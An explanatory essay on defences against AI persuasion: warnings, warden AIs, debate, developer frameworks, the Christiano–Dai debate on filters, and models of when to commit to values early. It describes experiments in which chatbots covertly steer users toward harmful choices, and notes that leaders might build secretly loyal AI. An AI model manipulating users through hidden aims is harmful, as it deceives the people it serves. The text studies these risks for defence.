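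A warning can help protect people from AI persuasion without revealing the chatbot's instructions. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed some participants a short paragraph explaining that people can prompt language models to persuade, and that the models may present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings reduced attitude change by 48%, with a plausible range of 37% to 59%. Also telling people which side the AI would take did not clearly increase the protection. The true reduction may be larger, because the AI usually argued against people's starting position, and some of them would have drifted back towards the middle anyway. The warnings did not clearly reduce trust in AI. The paper has not yet gone through peer review.

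If warnings continue to halve the effect, warned people would not be as easy to persuade as unwarned people are now until the effect doubles. Growth in computing power is projected to add 1.1 points a year, so a 12.6-point effect would take about 11 years to double. But better post-training could shorten this considerably, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that people may start to ignore a disclosure they see often.

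Warnings can also protect false beliefs. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) told ChatGPT to try to correct economic misconceptions, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves, while staying truthful. Some of the 2,144 participants first read that ChatGPT was biased against their party. The strongest version of this warning reduced persuasion by 28%, and the share of people who completely reversed their view fell from 34% to 22%. Warned participants wrote and argued more, so they were not simply ignoring the chatbot, but the extra effort did not bring them closer to what most economists believe.

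A longer lesson might help people tell good persuasion from bad. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) had participants play a game as a language model going through training, while a control group watched a video about the history of AI. Among 274 people who then talked to a persuasive chatbot, players had 42% lower odds of complying. If half of the control group had complied, about 37% of players would have. Among people who paid anything, players gave more than the control group to a charity but less to a chatbot that asked for money without a cause. A good defence should produce this pattern, but the groups were small and the difference may be due to chance.

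Warnings did not reduce the effect of a biased writing assistant that shifted people's views on subjects such as the death penalty. Some of the 2,582 participants in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* learned of the bias before they wrote and others afterwards, but "nothing helped", Mor Naaman said in UNN's report. People can argue with a chatbot they know is designed to persuade them, but they may not notice anything to argue with when an autocomplete suggestion appears while they are working out their own view.

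### A second AI that watches the conversation

Specific warnings during a conversation might work better than a general warning beforehand. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 Americans asked a chatbot for advice on a question they were unsure about. The chatbot had a harmful hidden aim, such as steering someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions. From the third reply onwards, the interface flagged manipulative replies for about half of the participants, who could click to see which phrase was manipulative and what the chatbot's aim might be. These participants' beliefs moved 3.3 points in the chatbot's direction, compared with 15.3 points without the flags, a reduction of 78%.

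Some of that reduction may come from people giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted. More importantly, the flags relied on the manipulative chatbot recording its tactic before each reply, which no real manipulator would do. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two of them agreed only moderately with each other, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with them.

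Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, tested a protector without such inside knowledge: a second AI, or "warden", that reads the conversation and sends the user private advice. Each of 120 participants made four decisions with an AI's help, including which job candidate to hire and which fund to invest in. In two of the four, the AI secretly tried to steer them toward a bad choice. It succeeded 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% with one, although the warden was an older and weaker model than the manipulator. In simulations with AI models in place of users, even wardens much weaker than the manipulator gave substantial protection.

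The warden may have succeeded where the classifier failed because its task was easier. The classifier had to name the tactic in each reply, while the warden only had to help someone make a decision. In the investment task, for example, it could compare the recommended fund with the others.

False alarms are the main cost. When the assistant was honest, the warden made people 8.6 percentage points less likely to make the right decision. If a share *q* of assistants are manipulative and every mistake is equally costly, the warden does more good than harm when

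35.0 × *q* > 8.6 × (1 − *q*)

This is true when *q* is above about 20%. If most assistants are honest, a warden that is always on could therefore make decisions worse overall. But if giving in to a manipulator is ten times as harmful as rejecting honest advice, the threshold falls to about 2%. False alarms may also do less harm than they seem to, since many people who refused an honest assistant access to their files offered it a reasonable alternative.

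### AI advocates on both sides

Courts rely on opposing lawyers to answer each other's misleading arguments, so jurors don't have to spot every trick themselves. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested the same idea with AI in five experiments with 507 people. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological subject, then read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended one statement each. The share who chose correctly rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Other participants questioned a single AI adviser that had to defend either the true or the false statement. Their accuracy did not improve (51.3% before, 48.8% after), which is what we would expect if people tended to follow whichever side they heard.

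An accuracy of 57.6% is only a little better than guessing. Combining several people's answers by weighted voting worked better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Debate made GPT-5.2 a more accurate judge but seemed to make Claude Sonnet 4 less accurate, so people can't simply leave the judging to another AI.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) describes a similar experiment on COVID-19 with 68 people, half of whom doubted the scientific consensus. Debates again led to more accurate judgements than a single adviser. Participants who accepted the consensus judged 65.5% of claims correctly when the adviser agreed with them but 52.6% when it disagreed, so a one-sided adviser can make well-informed people less accurate.

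In a debate, an opponent can point out what an accurate but selective case leaves out, which fact-checking would miss. Debate may not help against a bias that both advocates share, as copies of one model might. Both experiments used factual claims with known answers. On a question of values, researchers would have no known answer for checking whether a debate had improved anyone's judgement, though people would at least have heard both sides.

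### Developers' rules on manipulation

Developers can also limit how their own models are used to persuade people. The largest developers publish safety frameworks, which list the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model reaches a set threshold. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have moved in opposite directions on persuasion. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm.

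OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, treated persuasion as a tracked risk. The highest risk level described a model able to convince almost anyone to act against their own interest, which is close to the fear behind the argument for fixing values early. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked categories and said it would instead address the risk through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

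A slow change in what users care about might never count as severe harm in a high-stakes situation, so it might not meet even Google DeepMind's threshold. Neither framework restrains someone who runs another developer's open-weight model. For their own products, companies have simpler options, such as slowing replies to human speed, which removed AI's lead over coached debaters in contests run by Hackenburg and colleagues. But users like fast replies, so a company that slowed its chatbot could lose users to a competitor.

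### Whether AI filters could protect moral judgement

None of these experiments tested protection against an AI that gradually changes someone's moral views. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Wei Dai debated that problem online. Christiano expected automated systems to read most messages before people did and explain what effect each was meant to have. He argued that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much skill as writing one, because if an attacker can foresee that a message will mislead someone, an equally capable defender can too.

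He set out a simple case:

1. A person's AI cares about *X*, the judgement that the person would reach after ideal deliberation.
2. Nobody can carry out ideal deliberation, so the AI observes *X′*, the judgement the person actually reaches.
3. The AI then acts on *X″*, its best guess about *X*.
4. An attacker sends the person a message, *M*, to distort *X′* and, through it, *X″*.

If the AI has all the attacker's information, the attacker can't expect *M* to push *X″* in any particular direction, because the AI could predict the same push and would already have allowed for it.

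Suppose that *X* is the importance, from 0 to 100, that the person would give to animal suffering. The AI's initial guess is 50, with a standard deviation of 10. The person's actual judgement normally misses *X* by about 10 points as well, so the AI gives it and the initial guess equal weight. Now suppose that *M* raises people's judgements by 20 points on average but affects them so unevenly that the typical error doubles to 20 points. The AI should subtract 20 from the person's judgement and reduce its weight from 0.5 to

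10² ÷ (10² + 20²) = 0.2

If the person's judgement after reading *M* is 80, the AI's new estimate is

50 + 0.2 × (80 − 20 − 50) = 52

An AI that did not know about *M* would have moved to 65. The attacker has still done some damage, because the AI now learns much less from what its user thinks. If manipulative messages were everywhere, an AI following this rule would rely more and more on its user's older views, bringing it somewhat closer to fixing their values.

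Dai was worried about a different kind of attack, in which an AI holds what looks like an ordinary conversation about what is right but chooses every remark to lead to a particular conclusion. The conversation might depend on a philosophical mistake that neither the person nor their own AI can detect, because nobody yet knows which kinds of reasoning reliably lead to philosophical truth. This objection challenges the assumption that the person's AI can estimate *X*. In the example, that AI knows that *M* raises people's judgements by 20 points. It should subtract all 20 if *M* is a trick, but nothing if *M* is a good argument that ideal deliberation would have included. It can't determine which is the case just by predicting the effect of *M*. Moral anti-realism does not remove the problem, since people would still have to decide what counts as ideal deliberation. Christiano agreed that nobody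 has defined it.

Christiano also considered an attacker who thinks of several natural remarks and always sends the most persuasive one. Suppose honest remarks typically move someone's view by 2 points, equally often in either direction. If the attacker chooses the best of five each time, each remark moves the view an average of about 2.3 points in the attacker's direction. After 20 remarks the view has moved about 47 points, while honest remarks would typically have left it within about 9 points of where it began. A defender should notice such a steady drift well before the twentieth remark.

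But the defender has to know that honest remarks would have cancelled out, and an honest conversation also drifts if the better arguments favour one side. The attack breaks the assumption that the attacker and defender know the same things, because only the attacker saw the remarks it rejected. Christiano thought this difference could matter only when the right answer depends on something that other people know but the person and their AI do not. That may be common on moral questions, where people learn from one another's experience.

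Dai's other objection is that filters could block honest people. He guessed that a filter might predict what an uncompromised Dai would say and treat anything surprising as a sign that an attacker had influenced him. If he then changed his mind for good reasons, his own AI might warn him that saying so could get him blocked. Moral progress would depend on what the filters predicted, and an early mistake in them could become permanent, because anyone who tried to correct it would look like an attacker. The simple case leaves this problem out by assuming that the AI can learn about *X* from its user alone, although other people's views are also evidence. Christiano replied that a filter should judge a message by its effects rather than by whether its sender seems compromised, but he conceded that in philosophical conversations his proposal would look much like the one Dai described.

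Besides filters, Christiano suggested that people could ignore strangers, and that senders could put down a deposit they would lose if a message proved harmful. He also suggested postponing moral deliberation until the period of rapid technological change had passed. In the meantime, people would tell their AIs not to treat untrusted messages as evidence about what is good. Unlike a value commitment, this would leave later people free to change their minds. It would work only if people stopped deliberating, and Christiano worried that they would keep arguing online and tell their AIs not to interfere. Dai feared that people would freeze their present values instead. Christiano thought the whole problem, like cybersecurity, was not especially hard in principle but perhaps too hard for civilisation to manage in practice.

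The warden experiment supports Christiano on practical decisions, since even a weaker AI could protect people from a stronger one. But its false alarms are closer to what Dai feared. In the hiring task, the warden often mistook honest discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for manipulation, and most moral conversations consist of weighing considerations in this way.

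## When early commitment to values would be justified

If people can't be sure of protecting their moral judgement from AI, they could fix their values while they still trust that judgement. Whether they should do so soon depends on how much they would gain from another year of reflection and how much they would risk in that year.

### A simple model of waiting

Suppose that another year of reflection improves people's eventual choice of values by a share *r* of all the value the future could hold. In the same year, there is a chance *h* that persuasion compromises their judgement and leads them to choose worse values, at the cost of a share *c*. The expected loss is *h* × *c*, so waiting another year pays as long as

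*r* > *h* × *c*

The highest yearly risk at which waiting still pays is therefore *r* ÷ *c*. Nobody has measured any of these quantities, so the numbers here only illustrate how they interact. If *r* is 2% and *c* is 50%, the threshold is

0.02 ÷ 0.5 = 0.04

or 4% a year. If *h* starts at 1% and doubles every year, it reaches the threshold after two years, and people should then commit. If *h* stays at 1%, it never does.

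How fast the risk grows matters more than the exact value of reflection. Halving *r* to 1% lowers the threshold to 2%, but if *h* doubles every year, early commitment becomes justified only one year sooner. If *h* grew by 10% a year instead, *h* would take about 15 years to reach 4%.

The model assumes that reflection stays equally useful, which can't be true for long, because a gain of 2% a year would add up to all the value there is in 50 years. If the yearly gain instead shrinks by a tenth each year while *h* stays at 1%, it falls below the expected loss of 0.5% after about 13 years. Even a small, steady risk would then justify a commitment eventually, but people would already have made about three-quarters of the improvements that reflection could bring.

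The rule also covers only the coming year. Suppose *h* jumps to 6% for three years, until defences catch up, and then falls back to 1%. Each dangerous year brings a net loss of 1% (a gain of 2% minus an expected loss of 3%), or about 3% in total. Each year after that brings a net gain of 1.5%, so waiting makes up the loss in about two years. People who committed as soon as *h* passed 4% would miss everything they could have learned afterwards. A temporary peak in risk is therefore a much weaker reason to commit than a risk that will keep rising.

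### Why a persuasion score is not a yearly risk

The experiments can't supply a value for *h*, which is the probability that something happens within a year. AI moved policy attitudes by about 13 points in some of the contests with human persuaders, but that figure measures the size of a change of opinion, so it can't be compared with the 4%.

Suppose a conversation with AI moves people by 10 points in each of two countries. In one, people use many assistants with different biases, and any permanent decision needs several votes spread over years. In the other, almost everyone uses the same company's assistant, which pushes them all in one direction in the month before a single irreversible vote. An experiment would measure the same effect in both, but *h* could be close to zero in the first country and very high in the second.

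To estimate *h*, researchers would need to know how many people have such conversations, whether the effects are in the same direction, and whether they last until people make a decision. They would also need to know whether the conversations change values and whether people would object if they learned how the conversations worked. The growth of *h* is just as hard to estimate from the experiments. More computing power is projected to add only about a point a year to the effect of a conversation, far less than a doubling, but *h* could double in a year if many more people began to rely on one assistant.

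Survey answers also mix different kinds of beliefs. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes separates beliefs that strongly guide what people do from those they profess mainly to show they belong to a group. She thinks professed beliefs are probably easier to change and less consequential, although the more people profess a belief, the more likely some are to act on it. A ten-point shift in professed beliefs would therefore add less to *h* than the same shift in beliefs that strongly guide what people do.

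### What waiting is worth to an anti-realist

A moral realist can take *r* to stand for progress towards the moral truth, while an anti-realist can take it to stand for improvement by the person's own present standards. As before, people's judgement is compromised if they would reject the influence on it once they learned how that influence worked.

Some improvements of this kind are easy to recognise. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) imagines a man who wants his new puppy to be happy but does not know that it is a simple robot with no consciousness. He also imagines a woman who feels passionate about a cause, but would drop it if she realised that she was only trying to impress a friend. On learning the truth, both would say they had been making a mistake, and they could recognise this without appealing to moral facts.

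Many anti-realists generalise from such cases. On the view Carlsmith calls *idealizing subjectivism*, what is valuable for a person is whatever they would value after an ideal process, such as learning all the relevant facts. If that process had a single result, an anti-realist could treat that result much as a realist treats the truth, and reflection would bring people closer to it.

Carlsmith doubts there is a single result. A version of him with all the facts might need a brain the size of a galaxy. That version might prefer a universe of intricate light patterns to a world of happy puppies, for reasons he could never follow. He sees no obvious way to tell whether it had found something precious or gone wrong. The order in which people read books and meet one another could also lead them to different values, even if they all eventually learned the same facts.

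People could choose the ideal process by their present attitudes, but these often conflict, and the choice would put some of those attitudes beyond criticism. They could instead ask which process their ideal selves would choose, but that test is circular. Almost any process, even brainwashing, could pass it by producing someone who approves of that process. Carlsmith concludes that people partly have to create their values by choosing, and that imagined better selves can only advise them.

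This affects how *r* changes over time. Carlsmith imagines copies of himself that explore every argument and way of living and report back. He would trust them at first, but as they became harder to understand, he would lose any clear sense of what it would mean for them to go wrong. An anti-realist therefore has the strongest reason to wait while reflection is still correcting mistakes that people would recognise today, and much later *r* may have no definite value.

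It is also hard to say when influence compromises judgement. Carlsmith describes a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist might call it brainwashing before reading it and insight afterwards. One warning sign is that a method would have worked for any conclusion. Standard GPT-4o shows this sign, since it moved people about equally far towards and away from a conspiracy theory. However, Carlsmith notes that people who grew up in a different town would have become attached to that town instead, and few people think this discredits their attachment to their own. In *New circumstances, new values?*, Armstrong warns that even people's preferences about their own preferences may not settle such cases, because nobody has yet had a conversation that could rewrite their goals.

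How much an anti-realist gains by waiting depends on how likely they are to change their mind. Suppose that a group favours a set of values, A, over another, B, and sees a 60% chance that it would still favour A after ten more years of thought. A future built on the values it would end up with is worth 100, and one built on the others is worth 40. Committing to A now is worth, on average,

0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 40 = 76

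If the group waits and its judgement stays sound, it gets 100, so waiting is worth up to 24 more than committing now. If a choice made with compromised judgement is worth 50, waiting is better unless the chance that the group's judgement is compromised during the decade exceeds 48%, or about 6% a year. But if the group were 95% sure that it would still favour A, committing now would be worth 97, and the highest acceptable risk would fall to 6% over the decade, or about 0.6% a year.

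Anti-realists who are unsure of their values therefore have a good reason to wait, while those with settled convictions have much less to gain by waiting. One reader of Carlsmith's essay similarly argues that people with firm convictions could lose something they care about by deferring to a process they don't understand well. But the 95% has to be a realistic forecast, and a strong conviction today is only weak evidence of what someone will think in ten years. An anti-realist who doesn't mind what later people value has no reason to commit, because for them *c* is close to zero.

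Even people with settled convictions may not want humanity to commit to a set of values soon. They want their own values fixed in place, but a commitment for everyone would have to include much that they reject. They might prefer the risks of waiting to a permanent compromise with people they think are wrong.

### Whether a commitment could last

So far the model has assumed that people can make a permanent commitment whenever they like. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes how one could last, drawing on *AGI and Lock-in* by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do any mental work a human can. A government or alliance that dominated the world could use it to enforce a constitution indefinitely:

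1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and gives it the goal of enforcing it.
2. It gives the AGI the means to do so, for instance by building all military and police robots to obey the constitution.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single attack can destroy them all.
4. It reloads the original from time to time, to check that later versions have kept the same goal.

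MacAskill compares the last step to asking the ghosts of the American founders what they meant, instead of leaving the Supreme Court to interpret the Constitution. Values could also last if powerful people stopped dying of old age, or if they designed the next generation to share their preferences.

Nobody can make a commitment to values truly binding today. A commitment made now would depend on ordinary laws, treaties and company policies, all of which people can change. If AI persuaded a later majority to repeal it, the commitment would fail in the very case it was meant for. AI would have to be far more advanced to make a commitment truly binding, and by then it might also be far more persuasive. The case for early commitment therefore depends on AI becoming able to enforce a constitution before it can persuade people not to want one.

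Waiting may not keep the choice open either. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman use "lock-in" for any point after which far fewer outcomes remain likely, not only for a state that nobody can change. People could pass such a point without noticing. MacAskill expects this century to remove about a third of the uncertainty (measured as variance) about how good the long-term future will be, with most of that reduction coming from events other than human extinction or AI taking control.

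One group might therefore fix everyone's values while the others are still thinking. If the yearly chance of this is *g* and it would cost a share *d*, waiting pays only while

*r* > *h* × *c* + *g* × *d*

With *h* at 1%, *g* at 2% and *d* at 60%, the expected loss is 0.5% + 1.2% = 1.7% a year, just below the 2% gain from reflection. Every group can make the same calculation about its rivals, which gives each a reason to hurry. They would all do better if no group could commit the others to its values.

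### Objections to committing early

A commitment made in haste would preserve today's mistakes. MacAskill told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that nobody has a vision of how people and AI should live together, and said, "I have no clue what that good society looks like." He expects almost all future beings to be digital. If humans owned them all, most of the minds that ever exist might be property, but if they could all vote, they would soon outnumber human voters and decide everything. A permanent set of values would have to settle what status digital beings should have or leave it open, and few people have begun to think about it.

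A defender can reply that people should commit to a way of reasoning about values, not to particular conclusions. One reason, which MacAskill gives in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), is that a slightly wrong way of reasoning may correct itself, but someone with slightly wrong moral views will probably try to preserve them. However, AI can mislead people who are still reasoning about their values, so this kind of commitment gives up much of the protection that committing early was meant to provide. It would also have to specify the method, and as Carlsmith points out, deciding how much weight to give simple principles or common sense already depends on what people value.

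A second danger is that whoever writes, interprets and enforces the commitment gains power over everyone else. MacAskill notes that the developers of a superintelligent AI would have to decide whose orders or which constitution it follows. The most obvious arrangement would let their governing board decide whenever the constitution was unclear or needed changing. Leaders might also build AI systems that are secretly loyal to them.

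The risk that a small group takes control of an early commitment can outweigh the commitment's benefits. Suppose there is a 30% chance of this happening, and we would lose 60% of the future's value if it did. The expected loss is 18% of that value. If we would lose 50% from compromised judgement, the commitment would have to lower the chance of compromised judgement by 36 percentage points to break even. A defender of early commitment can answer that waiting also risks a takeover, because persuasive AI would give power to whoever used it first.

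Sharing control among many countries would make capture less likely, but arranging it takes time. MacAskill's example of a successful shared project is Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members started with interim agreements and took nine years to bring permanent ones into force. If *h* doubled every year from 1%, people would have only two years to negotiate a far more important agreement. Any commitment ready by then would probably have been written by only a few countries.

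AI may also have influenced the judgement that people want to preserve. Biased writing assistants can shift opinions without their users noticing, and people would probably use AI to help write the commitment. A defender of early commitment can reply that the influence will be worse later, so an imperfect judgement today is still the best one available. That reply is strong if the influence builds up, but weak if most of it soon fades. Voting twice, a year apart, would remove some of the temporary effects but delay the commitment by a year.

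Finally, fear of manipulation can do harm even if nobody manipulates anyone. Wei Dai counts it as a failure if people ask their AIs to protect their values from change when neither they nor the AIs can tell corruption from philosophical progress. In the most pessimistic scenario in Barnes's *Risks from AI persuasion*, people worry that disinformation will reach their children, so they become keen to use technology that locks in beliefs, and groups with different ideologies become almost completely isolated from one another.

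Many parents might welcome such technology. Barnes cites figures showing that in 2016 about 25% of people in the UK and 40% in the US would have been unhappy or upset if their child married someone from the opposing political party. MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* describes a more drastic form of the same danger, in which people alter their own minds so that no evidence can change a belief, perhaps under pressure from their community to prove their loyalty.

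Campaigning for a single public commitment to a few widely shared values could make people stop listening to one another, even though defenders might hope the commitment would reassure them enough to keep listening. To win support for it, campaigners would have to persuade the public that nobody's judgement will be worth trusting for much longer. People who believed this would have good reason to close themselves off at once.

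### Options between waiting and committing

The option with the fewest drawbacks is to record what people value now without binding anyone. Researchers could ask a large and varied group what they care about, why, and which kinds of influence they would object to, then store the answers where nobody can alter them. Later generations could compare their own views with the record and ask how any differences arose. This would help with the hardest part of recognising compromised judgement, which is finding out what people would have said before they were influenced. Someone could even train an AI on the record for people to consult. It would play a similar role to the original AGI in the enforced constitution, but without any power.

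A manipulated population could still dismiss a record as out of date, and sometimes they would be right to. Some of the recorded answers would also be beliefs that people professed but never acted on. But making a record gives up none of the benefits of reflection, so it is worth doing whatever the value of *h*.

People could also make commitments that expire unless someone renews them. MacAskill's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends this for major new laws and institutions, especially on questions that nobody yet knows how to answer. Thomas Jefferson argued in a letter to James Madison that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living. MacAskill suggests that a law could instead expire after the world's computers had done a set amount of computation. The law would then come up for renewal sooner if AI compressed decades of change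 into a few years.

The model can be used to compare such a commitment with the alternatives. Suppose it prevents 60% of the loss from compromised judgement, because many people will have recovered before the renewal date. Suppose it also gives up 20% of the gain from reflection, because people must wait before acting on what they learn. With *r* at 2% and *c* at 50%, the table shows the expected yearly gain or loss compared with a permanent commitment.

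| Yearly risk (*h*) | Waiting | Renewable commitment | Permanent commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +1.5% | +1.4% | 0 |
| 2% | +1.0% | +1.2% | 0 |
| 4% | 0 | +0.8% | 0 |
| 8% | −2.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 16% | −6.0% | −1.6% | 0 |

A permanent commitment becomes the better choice once *h* passes 4% if there is no renewable option, or 8% if there is. If *h* doubled every year, it would reach the higher threshold only one year later. Even above 8%, a permanent commitment would be justified only if the risk was likely to stay high, the commitment could survive a majority persuaded to abandon it, and no small group controlled it. The renewable commitment depends on people recovering from AI persuasion before they decide whether to renew. If AI kept persuading them without a break, they might renew a bad commitment or abandon a good one.

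Another approach is to protect deliberation, which could both lower *h* and raise *r*. MacAskill proposes an independent agency that would rate AI models on how well they help users form correct beliefs and make good decisions, including whether they avoid statements that are true but misleading. He also wants good AI advisers to reach as many people and governments as possible, because he thinks society is more likely to fail by relying too little on AI advice than too much. If these measures raised *r* to 3% and halved the initial *h* to 0.5%, the threshold would be 6%. A risk that doubled every year would reach it after about three and a half years instead of two.

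However, someone has to decide what good deliberation is, and they may get it wrong. Barnes thinks social media companies got it wrong when they took down posts suggesting that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. If AI systems applied a mistaken standard to most of what people read, the mistake could become very hard to find. Dai has the same worry about AI filters.

The last option is to delay choices that people can't undo. Compromised judgement would then do less harm, because people could reverse what they had decided, though AI would be just as persuasive. If delay lowered *c* from 50% to 10%, the threshold for *h* would rise from 4% to 20% a year. MacAskill suggests postponing decisions about who owns resources in space, since almost everything that people could ever use lies beyond the solar system. Countries could agree now on rules that would take effect only later, for example once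 the space economy reached 1% of the size of the Earth's.

Such delays need rivals to cooperate, and each may fear that another will secretly go ahead. MacAskill thinks the world will probably not wait before claiming resources in space. He sees some hope of slowing AI progress itself if it became very rapid, because most leaders would want to slow it, countries would deal with each other repeatedly, and they would probably detect cheating. Even if countries agreed to a delay, a persuaded majority could vote to end it. The agreement could make this harder by requiring two votes several years apart. That would protect against persuasion that fades, but not against persuasion that never stops.
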